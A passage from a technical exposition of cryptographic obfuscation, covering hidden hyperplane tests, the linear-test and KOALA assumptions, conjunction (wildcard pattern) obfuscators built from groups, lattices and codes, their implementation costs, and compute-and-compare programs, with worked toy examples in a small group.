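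The nonzero squares modulo 23 form a group of 11 elements, so p = 11. If a = (1, 3, 5) and g = 2, the obfuscator publishes (2^1, 2^3, 2^5), which is (2, 8, 9) modulo 23. On the input (2, 1, 10), the program computes 2^2 × 8^1 × 9^10 modulo 23, which reduces to 4 × 8 × 18 = 576, or 1 modulo 23, and accepts. The inner product is 2 + 3 + 50 = 55, a multiple of 11. On the input (2, 1, 4), the program gets 4 × 8 × 6 = 192, or 8 modulo 23, and rejects. The inner product is 25, or 3 modulo 11, and 2^3 = 8.

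The program stores d group elements and performs d exponentiations per check. Di Crescenzo and colleagues measured the speed of the (r, r^x) scheme, which takes one exponentiation. At that speed, checking a vector with 100 entries would take about 1.4 seconds.

All non-zero multiples of a define the same hyperplane, so we can scale a until its first non-zero entry is 1. In two dimensions this leaves only one secret number. The vector (1, s) gives the published pair (g, g^s), which is Canetti's obfuscation of the point function for s. To test a guess y, a user enters (y, −1), and the program computes g^y × g^(−s), which is 1 only if y = s. With g = 2 and s = 7, the pair is (2, 13), as in the earlier password example.

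### What queries reveal

The code reveals slightly more than a yes or no, because a rejected input produces a group element such as 8. In a large group, nobody can feasibly work out the exponent 3 from that element. A user can see when two inputs x and x′ give the same element, which happens exactly when ⟨a, x − x′⟩ = 0, but they could also learn this by querying a sealed box on x − x′.

Even a perfectly obfuscated program can reveal a great deal about a if the entries of a are easy to guess one at a time. In the example, a user who suspects that a₂ is 3 can enter (−3, 1, 0), which is (8, 1, 0) modulo 11, and the program accepts, which confirms the guess. Now suppose a has 1,000 entries, the first being 1 and the others random whole numbers from 0 to 255. Then a has 7,992 bits of min-entropy, but an attacker can find every entry with at most 999 × 256 = 255,744 queries. As with the sequence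 of five passwords in the first section, obfuscation cannot prevent this. The class is evasive only if, for every fixed non-zero x, the chance that ⟨a, x⟩ = 0 is negligible.

Someone who collects d − 1 linearly independent accepted vectors can also determine the hyperplane. In the example, (2, 1, 10) and (8, 1, 0) are both accepted, and only multiples of (1, 3, 5) are orthogonal to both.

### An assumption about linear tests

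A linear test picks a vector x and checks whether ⟨a, x⟩ = 0. Roughly, Canetti and colleagues assume that linear tests are the only useful thing an attacker can do with the published elements g^a₁, …, g^a_d. Under this assumption, for any two distributions of the secret vector a, an efficient attacker's advantage in telling them apart is at most a polynomial factor times the advantage of the best single linear test. The factor accounts for attackers who try many tests.

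The assumption covers far more than DDH does. Compare the vectors (1, s, s³) and (1, s, t), where s and t are random. A linear test on the first vector checks whether x₁ + x₂s + x₃s³ = 0. A non-zero cubic equation has at most three solutions modulo p, so the test almost never succeeds. It almost never succeeds on the second vector either. The assumption therefore implies that g^(s³) looks random to someone who has g and g^s. Canetti and colleagues know of no efficient way to recognise g^(s³), but DDH does not seem to rule one out. DDH is the special case that compares (1, a, b, ab) with (1, a, b, c) in four dimensions. The new assumption also has to hold when the entries have low entropy or depend on one another.

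The assumption gets stronger as d grows, since the version for d + 1 implies the version for d. For d = 1 it is trivially true, and for d = 2 it follows from the strong form of DDH that Canetti used for point functions. For d ≥ 3, the main evidence is a proof in the generic group model, which is weak support on its own. Every element a generic attacker computes has the form g^⟨a, x⟩ for an x it knows, so every comparison it makes is a linear test on a.

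Canetti and colleagues say that anyone could in principle refute the assumption by presenting two distributions that violate it. But those distributions may have no efficient description, and finding the best linear test for them may be hard.

### Why the theorem stops at constant dimension

For every a and every constant d, the scheme satisfies the version of the VBB definition in which the simulator may grow with the required accuracy. The proof generalises the list argument for point functions. For a given attacker and tolerance, there is a set V of polynomially many test vectors such that if two secrets a and b give the same yes-or-no answers on all of V, the attacker's chance of outputting 1 is nearly the same on their obfuscations. The simulator stores V, queries the black box on each vector, picks any b that fits the answers, obfuscates b, and runs the attacker on the result.

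Canetti and colleagues prove by contradiction that V exists. If no set of polynomial size works, then for any V of that size there is a pair of secrets that the attacker can distinguish but V cannot. Starting with an empty V, they repeatedly find such a pair and put one vector in a left pile and the other in a right pile. After each round they enlarge V so that no single linear test separates many pairs. For every group T of at most d − 2 vectors already in the piles, they add a basis of the vectors orthogonal to T and to the new left vector, and do the same for the new right vector. A linear algebra argument then shows that any x separates only about d of the pairs.

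The attacker separates every pair, but not always at the same level. Its chance of outputting 1 might go from 10% to 20% for one pair and from 70% to 80% for another. So the proof keeps a large group of pairs whose two chances lie on either side of a common threshold. A new attacker runs the old one many times on a given obfuscation, estimates its chance of outputting 1, and compares the estimate with the threshold. The new attacker can tell the left pile from the right pile almost every time, while a linear test hardly ever can, which contradicts the assumption.

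The limiting factor is the number of groups T, which grows like the size of the piles to the power d − 2. With 1,000 pairs, the piles hold 2,000 vectors, and the next round considers 2,001 groups for d = 3 but about 6 × 10^21 for d = 10. Conversely, if V is limited to n^c vectors, the piles reach a size of only about n^(c/d). For constant d, a large enough c makes this exceed any given polynomial, but if d grows with n, the piles may be too small to contradict the assumption. The scheme itself runs in any dimension, and Canetti and colleagues describe no attack that starts to work when d grows.

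### Higher dimensions with a weaker guarantee

The assumption gives security directly if the owner draws a at random from a distribution where every fixed non-zero x has a negligible chance of being orthogonal to a. This also holds for a uniformly random vector, so no linear test can tell the two apart, and by the assumption the published elements look like d random group elements. They still do if we keep only the vectors with some property that a noticeable fraction of them have, so the code does not help anyone guess whether a has that property. This gives distributional VBB security, and d need not be constant, provided the assumption holds in dimension d.

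An alternative that covers every a is VGB security, which allows the simulator unlimited computation. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues prove in *On Virtual Grey Box Obfuscation for General Circuits* that an obfuscator is VGB secure exactly when it satisfies a condition called strong indistinguishability obfuscation. This condition requires that if two distributions of programs almost always agree with the same function on any fixed input, then obfuscations drawn from them are computationally indistinguishable. For hyperplanes, the assumption about linear tests implies this condition, so the scheme is VGB secure in every dimension where the assumption holds.

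The simulator keeps a list of programs that could be in the black box. It first makes the queries that rule out as many candidates as possible. When no query rules out many more, it checks whether the attacker could still behave differently on the real program than on a typical candidate. If so, a short list of further queries reveals the difference and rules out more candidates. Finding these queries can take a very long time, and they depend on earlier answers. For hyperplanes of constant dimension, a constant number of rounds is enough, so an efficient simulator can store all the query lists it might need, which gives full VBB security. For larger d, VGB security is still useful if a is well spread, as it is for point functions.

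*Obfuscating Simple Functionalities from Knowledge Assumptions* (Beullens and Wee, 2022) proposes a different assumption, the Knowledge of Orthogonality Assumption (KOALA). Suppose a vector v is drawn at random from a subspace V, a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling. Under KOALA, if an attacker can tell the group elements g^v₁, …, g^vₙ from random ones, then some efficient algorithm outputs a non-zero vector orthogonal to all of V, with a probability at most polynomially smaller than the attacker's advantage. An obfuscated hyperplane is the case where V is the line of all multiples of a, because choosing g at random has the same effect as multiplying a by a random factor. The orthogonal vector is then an input that the program accepts.

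The algorithm that KOALA assumes to exist is given only the attacker, not the program, so it can succeed only if the attacker already contains a good guess. If a comes from an evasive distribution, no such guess exists, and the published elements look random. KOALA covers vectors with n entries when p has about n bits, so d can grow here too. Beullens and Wee prove that KOALA holds in the generic group model. In that model, the algorithm runs the attacker on made-up group elements, records which combinations the attacker computes, and outputs the difference of two of them.

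### Several programs at once

The theorem covers one obfuscated hyperplane. Canetti and colleagues write that they do not know how to prove from their assumption that even two are secure when published together. An owner who publishes programs for a and for a related vector b, or two programs for the same a, therefore has no VBB guarantee. Canetti and colleagues also extend the construction to a program that returns a hidden l-bit message on every non-zero vector in the hyperplane. They build it from l + 1 obfuscated hyperplanes, in the same way as the digital lockers of the previous section, and prove it secure only by assuming that l + 1 obfuscations are secure together.

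The gap is narrower for random secrets. Two programs in dimension d together contain 2d group elements, with exponents (t₁a, t₂b) for independent random factors t₁ and t₂. A linear test on this longer vector checks whether t₁⟨a, x⟩ + t₂⟨b, y⟩ = 0. If a and b each come from an evasive distribution, this equation almost never holds, however closely a and b are related. The assumption in dimension 2d therefore implies that the two programs together look random. Security for every pair of vectors remains unproved.

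In two dimensions, Beullens and Wee claim to prove under KOALA that any polynomial number of Canetti's point-function programs together satisfy full VBB security, where Bitansky and Canetti had only VGB. Whenever their simulator discovers a secret, it builds a new attacker with that secret inside and uses KOALA again to look for the next one. KOALA as they define it guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists for each new attacker, but gives no way for the simulator to find it. In the generic group model, the simulator can use the explicit algorithm above. Outside that model, the step seems to need a stronger form of KOALA that also supplies the algorithm.

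### Signatures from a hidden plane

Canetti and colleagues use their obfuscator to build a one-time signature scheme, in which each key can safely sign only one message. The secret key is a plane in three dimensions, the public key is an obfuscated program that tests whether a point lies on that plane, and a signature is a point on the plane that depends on the message.

1. The signer picks random non-zero numbers s₁, s₂ and c modulo p, and publishes c and the obfuscation of (s₁, s₂, 1).
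2. To sign a number m, the signer computes the σ for which s₁cm + s₂σ + 1 = 0 modulo p. The signature is (cm, σ).
3. To verify it, anyone checks that the first number is cm and that the obfuscated program accepts (cm, σ, 1).

In the toy group, let s₁ = 3, s₂ = 5, c = 2 and g = 2. The published program is (8, 9, 2). To sign m = 4, the signer needs 3 × 8 + 5σ + 1 to be a multiple of 11, which gives σ = 6, since 24 + 30 + 1 = 55. The signature is (8, 6). Signing a second message would give a second equation in s₁ and s₂, and anyone could then solve for both.

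The basic scheme resists only forgers who choose their target message before seeing the public key. A standard conversion removes this restriction with a chameleon hash function, which lets anyone holding a secret trapdoor easily find inputs with the same hash. The DDH assumption is enough to build such a function.

The scheme also tolerates partial leaks of the secret key, which has 2n bits if p has n bits. Forging remains infeasible even if the attacker learns the output of any function of the key, as long as that output is at most n − ω(log n) bits long, which is almost half the key's length. The ω(log n) term means that the limit falls short of n by more than any constant multiple of log n. The bound is tight because a function that outputs the σ for some fixed message leaks n bits and gives the attacker a forgery. At the time, this matched the best bound for signatures that avoid general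 zero-knowledge proofs, though Canetti and colleagues note that their assumption is much stronger.

### Subspaces and small fields

A hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the whole space. We could test membership in a smaller subspace by publishing a program for each of several hyperplanes whose intersection is that subspace, but users could then test each hyperplane separately. Later constructions hide the whole subspace in one program, mostly over the field with two elements, where vectors are bit strings and addition is modulo 2. A single hyperplane cannot be kept secret there, because it contains half of all vectors and a user can find it with a few queries per bit. The hidden subspace must therefore have far fewer dimensions than the whole space.

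Zhandry introduced subspace-hiding obfuscation to help build public-key quantum money, quantum banknotes that anyone can check. *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2021) states the security condition as a game. The attacker chooses a subspace S₀ of dimension d₀ and receives an obfuscated membership test, either for S₀ or for a random larger subspace of dimension d₁ that contains S₀. The obfuscation is secure if the attacker cannot tell which test it received. Any iO obfuscator meets this condition if injective one-way functions exist, meaning one-way functions that give every input its own output, and if |F|^(n−d₁) is exponentially large, where F is the field and n is the length of the vectors.

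*Quantum Lightning Never Strikes the Same State Twice* (2017) uses a proof that enlarges the subspace S₀ one dimension at a time. The program tests membership in S₀ by applying a linear map that sends exactly the vectors of S₀ to 0, then comparing the result with 0. The proof switches to a program that also accepts when the result is a random value x*. Noticing the switch would require finding x*, which the one-way function hides. Modulo 2, the set {0, x*} is a subspace, so the new program tests membership in a subspace with one more dimension, and iO lets the proof replace it with an ordinary test for that subspace. Over larger fields, {0, x*} is not a subspace, so the program first divides the result by its first entry so that all multiples of x* pass.

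*Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) states a version that holds against quantum attackers, assuming iO and one-way functions that resist them. It uses strings of 4n bits and subspaces of dimension 2n and 3n, so a random string falls into the larger subspace with probability 2^-n. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) extends the proof from membership tests to a more general notion, subspace-hiding functions. All of these results give a narrower guarantee than VBB, because they show only that an attacker cannot distinguish an obfuscated subspace from an obfuscated random larger one. They also carry the overhead of iO, whereas the construction by Canetti and colleagues needs only d group elements.

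Other constructions avoid both iO and large prime fields. The compute-and-compare obfuscator of Wichs and Zirdelis handles affine tests under LWE. Galbraith and Li (2022), in *Obfuscation of Evasive Algebraic Set Membership*, handle sets defined by polynomial equations, including equations of degree greater than one, over a finite field of any size. Their first construction assumes only a family of preimage-resistant hash functions.

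They prove input-hiding security, which means that nobody can find an input that the program accepts. This is neither stronger nor weaker than VBB, because an input-hiding program may reveal other facts about the secret, and a VBB program may reveal an accepted input. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues argued the latter for hyperplanes in general. Canetti and colleagues' scheme does hide its accepted inputs when a is uniformly random, because anyone who could find a non-zero accepted vector could also compute discrete logarithms in the group.

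## Conjunctions, or pattern matching with wildcards

A conjunction is a test that checks only some positions of its input. Its secret is a pattern such as 1∗0, in which each position holds 0, 1 or a wildcard (∗). The test accepts an input if it matches the pattern at every position that isn't a wildcard. The pattern 1∗0 accepts 100 and 110 and rejects the other six strings of three bits. The name comes from logic, where this test is written "x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0". One use is the software patch from the first section, since one pattern can block a whole family of dangerous inputs. *New Obfuscation Scheme for Conjunctions* (2023) also mentions biological recognition and blocking SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through a web form.

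A pattern without wildcards is a point function. If the wildcard positions can be public, a point-function obfuscator is enough, because the program can delete those positions from the input and compare the rest with a secret string. A conjunction obfuscator must hide which positions matter as well as the values there.

### When a conjunction is evasive

A user can learn any pattern with only a few fixed positions by querying the program. If 10 of 128 positions are fixed, the program accepts a random input with probability 1 in 1,024, so the user soon finds an accepted input. The user can then flip each bit of that input in turn to learn which positions are fixed. For the pattern 1∗0 and the accepted input 110, the program rejects 010 and 111 but accepts 100, so only the second position is a wildcard. VBB security is trivial for such patterns. A conjunction can be evasive only if its number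 of fixed positions grows faster than log n, where n is the length of the pattern.

The fixed values must also be hard to guess, and high min-entropy of the whole pattern does not guarantee this. Suppose each position is independently a 1 or a wildcard, with equal probability. The pattern then has n bits of min-entropy, but the input 111…1 always passes, because the only uncertainty is where the wildcards are. Several theorems therefore use a stricter measure, the entropy given wildcards, which is the pattern's min-entropy once the wildcard positions are known and is 0 in this example.

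Beullens and Wee show that a distribution over patterns is evasive if the whole pattern has more than n bits of min-entropy, by a super-logarithmic margin. Exactly 2^n patterns accept any given input x, because each position of the pattern can hold either the matching bit or a wildcard. If no single pattern has probability above 2^-(n+k), then x is accepted with probability at most 2^-k. Uniformly random patterns easily meet the condition, since there are 3^n of them, which gives about 1.58n bits of min-entropy.

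### Multiplying hidden numbers

The first obfuscators for conjunctions used a product to test whether an input matches the pattern. For each position, the owner picks two secret numbers, one for an input bit of 0 and one for an input bit of 1, and makes them equal if the position is a wildcard. For the pattern 1∗0, these could be 2 and 3 at the first position, 5 and 5 at the second, and 7 and 4 at the third. The target is the product of the numbers that match the pattern, 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. The inputs 110 and 100 match and both give 105, while 010 doesn't match and gives 2 × 5 × 7 = 70.

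If the program contained these numbers in plain form, the two 5s would expose the wildcard. The owner therefore multiplies each secret number s by a fresh random number r and publishes hidden versions of r and rs. A user multiplies the hidden rs values for the chosen bits, then does the same with the hidden r values. A final published pair hides the target in the same way, so the user can check whether the secret numbers for those bits multiply to the target. The hiding method must let users multiply hidden numbers and test two results for equality. An ordinary group is not enough, because users can add hidden exponents by multiplying g^a and g^b, but they cannot multiply a by b.

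*Obfuscating Conjunctions* (Brakerski and Rothblum, 2013) used multilinear maps, which allow a limited number of multiplications on encoded values. Cryptographers had proposed the first candidates for these maps that same year. The security theorem applies to patterns drawn at random, with the mild assumption that, essentially, the pattern has enough entropy given the wildcard positions. It sets no separate limit on the number of wildcards. By 2016, when *Obfuscating Conjunctions under Entropic Ring LWE* (Brakerski, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues) replaced the maps, attacks had broken many of the assumptions about them. The attacks relied on encodings of zero. An attacker who cannot find an input that an evasive program accepts may never obtain such an encoding, so obfuscators for evasive functions had some hope of surviving.

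Brakerski and colleagues hide numbers with lattices instead. The scheme has a public matrix for each stage of the computation, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. The hidden version of a small number s at the first stage is a matrix R₁ with small entries such that A₀R₁ = sA₁ + e₁, where e₁ consists of small errors. If R₂ hides t at the next stage, so that A₁R₂ = tA₂ + e₂, then

A₀R₁R₂ = (sA₁ + e₁)R₂ = stA₂ + se₂ + e₁R₂.

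The last two terms are still small, so the product R₁R₂ hides st. To compare two results, a user multiplies their difference by A₀ and checks whether the outcome is small. Finding a small matrix such as R₁ takes a secret trapdoor for A₀, which only the owner has.

The "numbers" are polynomials, because the scheme uses ring-LWE, a more compact version of LWE. The proof needs an entropic variant of the ring-LWE assumption, in which the secret is the product of a secret selection from a public list of small polynomials. Noisy multiples of this product are assumed to look random as long as the selection has enough entropy. Brakerski and colleagues fairly call this a generalisation of a well-studied problem, but they do not derive it from ordinary ring-LWE. They knew of no ring-LWE counterpart to the theorem that plain LWE stays hard for low-entropy secrets, and their secrets would have had too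 little entropy for one to apply anyway.

Their theorem covers every efficiently samplable distribution of patterns that has enough entropy given the wildcard positions, even if the attacker has auxiliary input. The simulator makes no queries and does not depend on the distribution. The proof first shows that the obfuscated program is computationally indistinguishable from a simulated one when the entropy is at least α bits. It then shows that the program hides any yes-or-no fact about the pattern by treating that fact as additional auxiliary input. The fact lowers the entropy by at most one bit, so α + 1 bits suffice. A year later, Wichs and Zirdelis obfuscated conjunctions under ordinary LWE, as a special case of compute-and-compare programs.

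### A polynomial in the exponent

Bishop, Kowalczyk and colleagues published a much simpler scheme in 2018. It needs only a group of prime order p and the fact that the value at 0 of a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 is a weighted sum of its values at any n other points. The weights depend only on the points.

1. Pick a random polynomial f(t) = a₁t + a₂t² + … + aₙ₋₁tⁿ⁻¹ modulo p. It has no constant term, so f(0) = 0.
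2. Assign the point 2i + b to position i and bit b.
3. For each of the 2n points, publish g^f(2i+b) if the pattern allows bit b at position i, and a random group element otherwise. A wildcard allows both bits.
4. To test an input, take the n elements that correspond to its bits, raise each to its weight, and multiply the results. Accept if the product is 1.

For an accepted input, all n elements contain true values of f, so the product is g^f(0) = g^0 = 1. For any other input, at least one random element enters the product, so the product equals 1 with probability 1/p.

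For example, the pattern 1∗0 can be encoded with p = 11, f(t) = t² + 3t, and g = 2 in the group of squares modulo 23. The pattern allows the points 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the values at 2 and 7 are random.

| Point | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and bit | 1st is 0 | 1st is 1 | 2nd is 0 | 2nd is 1 | 3rd is 0 | 3rd is 1 |
| Exponent | 5 (random) | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 (random) |
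| Published element | 9 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 6 |

The input 110 selects the points 3, 5 and 6, whose weights are 5, 2 and 5 modulo 11. The weighted sum is 5 × 7 + 2 × 7 + 5 × 10 = 99, a multiple of 11, so 13^5 × 13^2 × 12^5 is 1 modulo 23 and the program accepts. The input 010 selects 2, 5 and 6, with weights 8, 7 and 8. The weighted sum is 40 + 49 + 80 = 169, which is 4 modulo 11, so the program computes 2^4 = 16 and rejects.

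The program has to keep the values in exponents. If it published them directly, they would form a noisy codeword of a Reed-Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code, with correct values at the allowed points and errors at the forbidden ones. Once half of the positions are wildcards, a standard decoder could then recover f and the pattern. Decoders have to multiply unknown values by one another, which nobody can do when the values are in exponents. An honest user only needs weighted sums, which can be computed in the exponents.

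In the generic group model, an attacker can also compute only weighted sums. Any n − 1 values of f are independent random numbers, so a weighted sum that is certain to be 0 must involve at least n points, all of them allowed. Honest inputs use one point from each position. An attacker may instead use both points of one position and neither point of another, which works only if the first position is a wildcard. If each position is independently a wildcard with probability α, and otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability, this succeeds with probability α. Using one point from each of the two positions succeeds with probability ((1 + α)/2)², which is never smaller. For α = 3/4, the probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.77. On random patterns, such tests therefore do no better than ordinary guesses.

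Bishop and colleagues proved distributional VBB security in the generic group model for uniformly random patterns with a fixed number of wildcards, up to three quarters of the positions. Bartusek, Lepoint and colleagues (2019), in *New Techniques for Obfuscating Conjunctions*, used a new combinatorial argument to raise this limit to n − ω(log n) wildcards for patterns of length n, still in the generic group model. Beullens and Wee independently reached the same limit using KOALA, the assumption from the previous section, instead of the generic group model. This limit is essentially the best possible, because an attacker can recover patterns with fewer fixed positions just by querying the program.

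### Patterns that the polynomial scheme exposes

Real patterns are rarely uniformly random, and the unusual tests matter for non-uniform patterns. In the small example, an attacker can combine the points 3, 4 and 5 with weights 10, 7 and 6. The sum is 70 + 42 + 42 = 154 = 14 × 11, so the product is 1. The attacker learns that the first position allows a 1 and the second is a wildcard, without guessing anything about the third.

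Beullens and Wee use the same idea to show that the scheme does not satisfy the VBB definition. They combine both points of every position in the first half of the pattern. The product is 1 if the whole first half consists of wildcards, and almost certainly not otherwise. With 128 positions, this test takes a single computation, while someone who could only query the function would have to guess the 64 bits in the other half before any input was accepted.

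An attacker who has n allowed points can also compute g^f(t) for every other point t, again with weighted sums, and compare the result with the published element. In the example, the points 3, 4 and 5 give 12 at the point 6, which matches, and 16 at the point 7, where the program has 6. So the third position is 0. Filters that ignore the first 64 bits of a message and look for a random 64-bit signature in the rest are evasive, but anyone who guesses that the first half is ignored can read the signature out of the code.

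Beullens and Wee explain the leak by showing that the published elements obfuscate a different function, which they call the big subset function. Its secret is the set Y of allowed points, and it accepts any subset of Y with at least n members. The scheme is fully VBB secure for this function under KOALA. If an attacker gains anything from the code, then under KOALA the simulator can obtain the weights of a combination equal to 1. The points with non-zero weights form an accepted set, and the simulator finds all of Y by adding one point at a time.

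So the code reveals exactly what queries to the big subset function would reveal. To answer such a query using only the pattern test, a simulator may have to try every way of filling the positions the set leaves out. A set of n points covers at least half of the positions, so there are at most 2^(n/2) fillings. The scheme therefore satisfies a weaker version of VBB in which the simulator runs for about 2^(n/2) steps, and the attack shows that this bound is essentially tight. If the pattern has at most w wildcards, about 2^w steps are enough, so patterns with only logarithmically many wildcards get full VBB security, for every pattern and not just random ones.

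For patterns drawn at random, Beullens and Wee prove distributional security whenever the min-entropy exceeds n by a super-logarithmic amount, the same threshold that guarantees an evasive distribution. Just below it, they find evasive distributions on which the scheme fails. In one of them, the first a positions are random bits, the next a are wildcards, and each of the rest is 0 or a wildcard. The pattern has n − a bits of min-entropy and is evasive if a grows faster than log n. But an attacker can combine both points of each known wildcard with the 0-points of the later positions, which gives n allowed points without using the random bits. An owner with a structured pattern would need to check it against all such tests. The 2016 lattice scheme is a safer choice because its theorem covers both this example and the message filter.

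Beullens and Wee also cut the program from 2n group elements to n + 1. The weights of honest inputs span only n + 1 of the 2n dimensions, so the owner can publish n + 1 suitable combinations of the original elements. Bartusek and colleagues found an equivalent "dual" form, which also handles alphabets of exponential size instead of bits. But small repairs cannot remove the leak. Beullens and Wee consider all schemes that publish g^v₁, …, g^vₘ for a random vector v from a subspace that depends on the pattern, and that test inputs with one weighted sum. Every such scheme has a set of roughly n/log m positions and a single weighted sum that detects whether everything outside the set is a wildcard. This breaks VBB security unless the same sum is also 0 for nearly all random patterns. Schemes with only n + 1 elements cannot meet this condition, so none of them is VBB secure.

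### Random codes instead of groups

The polynomial scheme needs a group only because Reed-Solomon codes are easy to decode. Bartusek and colleagues replace the polynomial with a random binary linear code, which nobody knows how to decode efficiently, so they no longer need the group. Their proof uses the standard learning-parity-with-noise assumption (LPN), the counterpart of LWE for bits. Each LPN equation gives the parity of a random subset of some secret bits, flipped with a fixed probability such as 1/8. LPN assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these noisy parities from random bits. Their proof answers a question Bishop and colleagues had left open, whether this simple approach can be proved secure outside idealised models.

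In outline, allowed points hold bits of a random codeword and forbidden points hold random bits. A user takes the n bits that match an input and checks whether they fit the code. Random bits pass a single check half the time, so the code must allow many checks. If half the positions are wildcards, a quarter of the 2n bits are random. Half of those match the codeword by chance, so one bit in eight is wrong. More wildcards mean less noise, which makes the LPN problem easier to attack.

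Security also requires longer patterns than in a group. Suppose a pattern has 128 positions, 64 of them wildcards, and the code has dimension 100, which leaves 28 checks. About 32 of the 256 bits are wrong. An attacker can pick 100 bits at random, solve for the codeword and test whether it matches most of the remaining bits. The chosen bits are all correct about once in 30 million tries, and an ordinary computer can make that many. In a large group, a random element is almost never correct by chance, so an attacker has to avoid all 64 forbidden points.

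Bartusek and colleagues also have a construction whose security needs no assumptions, for patterns with at most n^δ wildcards, where δ is any constant below 1. If n = 1,024 and δ = 1/2, the pattern can have up to 32 wildcards. The first section's argument that an unconditional proof for password checks would settle whether P equals NP doesn't apply here, because the program accepts some wrong inputs. For example, suppose a program for the case without wildcards stores a random 64-bit linear hash of a 128-bit password. Any particular wrong guess passes with probability 2^-64, but around 2^64 strings pass. An attacker with unlimited computing time could find all of them but couldn't tell which one is the password.

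An attacker might look for one of the wrongly accepted inputs. For δ below 1/2, Bartusek and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the program errs, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The secrecy of the pattern still requires no assumption. Another approach reduces some conjunctions to near-match tests, which a subset-product scheme can obfuscate.

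### The lattice scheme in practice

Cousins, Di Crescenzo and colleagues presented a working version of the 2016 lattice scheme in *Implementing Conjunction Obfuscation under Entropic Ring LWE*, at the 2018 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Implementing the scheme directly was impractical. Every multiplication of hidden numbers increases the errors, so a 64-bit pattern, which needs 65 multiplications in a row, requires enormous parameters. They estimated that a direct implementation for such a pattern would take up 22,200 terabytes.

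Processing eight positions at a time shortened the chain. Each step then has 256 secret numbers, one for each byte value, and byte values that agree on the fixed positions share a number. This reduced the estimated program size to 77 terabytes, and a more compact form of the matrices brought the real program below one terabyte. The table shows results on a server with 64 cores and 2 terabytes of memory. The last column gives the number of processor cycles needed for the easier of two attacks, guessing inputs or attacking the lattice problem.

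| Pattern | Ring dimension | Program size | Time to obfuscate | Time per check | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, 8 wildcards | 1,024 | 5.85 GB | 6.2 min | 0.032 s | 2^53 |
| 64 bits, 16 wildcards | 1,024 | 77 GB | 0.7 h | 0.29 s | 2^60 |
| 64 bits, 16 wildcards | 8,192 | 748 GB | 6.7 h | 2.45 s | 2^73 |

A desktop computer with four cores could also check an input against the 32-bit pattern in 43 milliseconds, and Cousins and colleagues conclude that obfuscation of this size is already practical. The running time is practical, but the pattern has only 24 fixed bits, so an attacker needs about 17 million guesses to find an accepted input. Cousins and colleagues estimate that this would take one processor core 39 days. No obfuscator could raise the number of guesses needed, and the figure of 2^53 is that high only because each check is slow. The 64-bit pattern in the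 last row is much stronger, at about 110,000 core-years. These estimates assume that the entropic version of ring-LWE is as hard as the ordinary one, because nobody had measured the difference.

With a 2,050-bit prime modulus, as in the point-function tests of Di Crescenzo and colleagues, the polynomial scheme needs 128 group elements for a 64-bit pattern, or about 33 kilobytes. That is roughly 20 million times smaller than the 748 GB program. Each check takes 64 exponentiations, or about 0.9 seconds on one core at the speed they measured. Even with up to a megabyte of precomputed powers for each element, the program would stay below 130 megabytes. The lattice scheme has better security. Its proof covers structured patterns and avoids idealised groups, and it has no known efficient quantum attack, unlike the polynomial scheme.

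A conjunction over bits is a linear threshold rule, since it accepts when the number of matching fixed positions reaches its maximum. Cousins and colleagues also used obfuscated conjunctions to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. They reduced each image to a few numbers and tested whether these fell inside a box, which a conjunction over larger alphabets can express. A useful digit recogniser has to accept ordinary images of its digit, so anyone with such an image can find the sides of the box by changing one number at a time. The security theorem covers only patterns whose fixed values are hard to guess, so it does not protect this classifier.

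## Compute-and-compare programs

A compute-and-compare program consists of a function f and a target y, and outputs 1 on input x if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. If f returns its input unchanged, the program is a point function. If f picks out certain positions of the input, the program is a conjunction. The tests in the previous sections do little with their input before they accept or reject it, but f can be any efficient computation, such as decrypting a file, running a long simulation or evaluating a neural network.

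In 2017, Wichs and Zirdelis showed how to obfuscate all such programs under LWE, provided that y is hard to guess even for someone who knows f. Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently showed the same in *Lockable Obfuscation*, with a nearly identical construction. They call y the lock because their program releases a hidden message when f(x) equals y.

### What the theorem guarantees

The security parameter λ sets the size of the keys and matrices in the scheme. Wichs and Zirdelis assume LWE and consider any efficient way of drawing f, y and some auxiliary input z such that y has at least λ^ε bits of pseudo-entropy given f and z, where ε > 0 is any constant. They prove that no efficient algorithm given z can tell the obfuscated program from the output of a simulator given only the size of f and the lengths of its input and output. Distributional VBB security follows by the argument that Brakerski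 and colleagues used for conjunctions.

Pseudo-entropy is the computational version of min-entropy. A value y has k bits of pseudo-entropy given f if no efficient algorithm that has f can tell y from a value with k bits of min-entropy given f. Goyal and colleagues state their theorem for the simplest case, where y is uniformly random and independent of f and the message.

The words "given f" are the most demanding part of the condition. Anyone who has the source code of f and can find an accepted input x can compute y as f(x). The theorem therefore covers only programs whose accepted inputs are hard to find even with full knowledge of f. This excludes some evasive classes. The hyperplane test ⟨a, x⟩ = 0 accepts the zero vector for every a, so f(0) reveals y however we write the test as a compute-and-compare program. *Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption*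 (Kluczniak, 2022) lists hyperplane tests among the trivial consequences of the 2017 result. That is right for a test ⟨a, x⟩ = b with an unpredictable b, but not for hyperplanes through the origin.

The bound λ^ε is asymptotic, so it doesn't give a safe target size for a particular λ. With λ = 128 and ε = 1/2, it is about 11 bits, and an attacker can try all 2,048 values of an 11-bit target. Wichs and Zirdelis also warn that the actual security gets worse as ε approaches 0. An owner would choose a target with at least 128 bits of entropy and rely on the theorem mainly to show that this number need not grow with the size of f.

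Some targets have no pseudo-entropy but are still hard to compute. For example, f might contain π(y), where π is a one-way permutation. Since π(y) determines y, an algorithm can easily check whether a candidate is the real target, but it cannot efficiently find the target. Wichs and Zirdelis extend the theorem to all targets that no efficient algorithm can predict from f and z, if they also assume either the random oracle model or the extremely lossy functions that Zhandry built from the exponential hardness of DDH.

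### Turning a computation into a path

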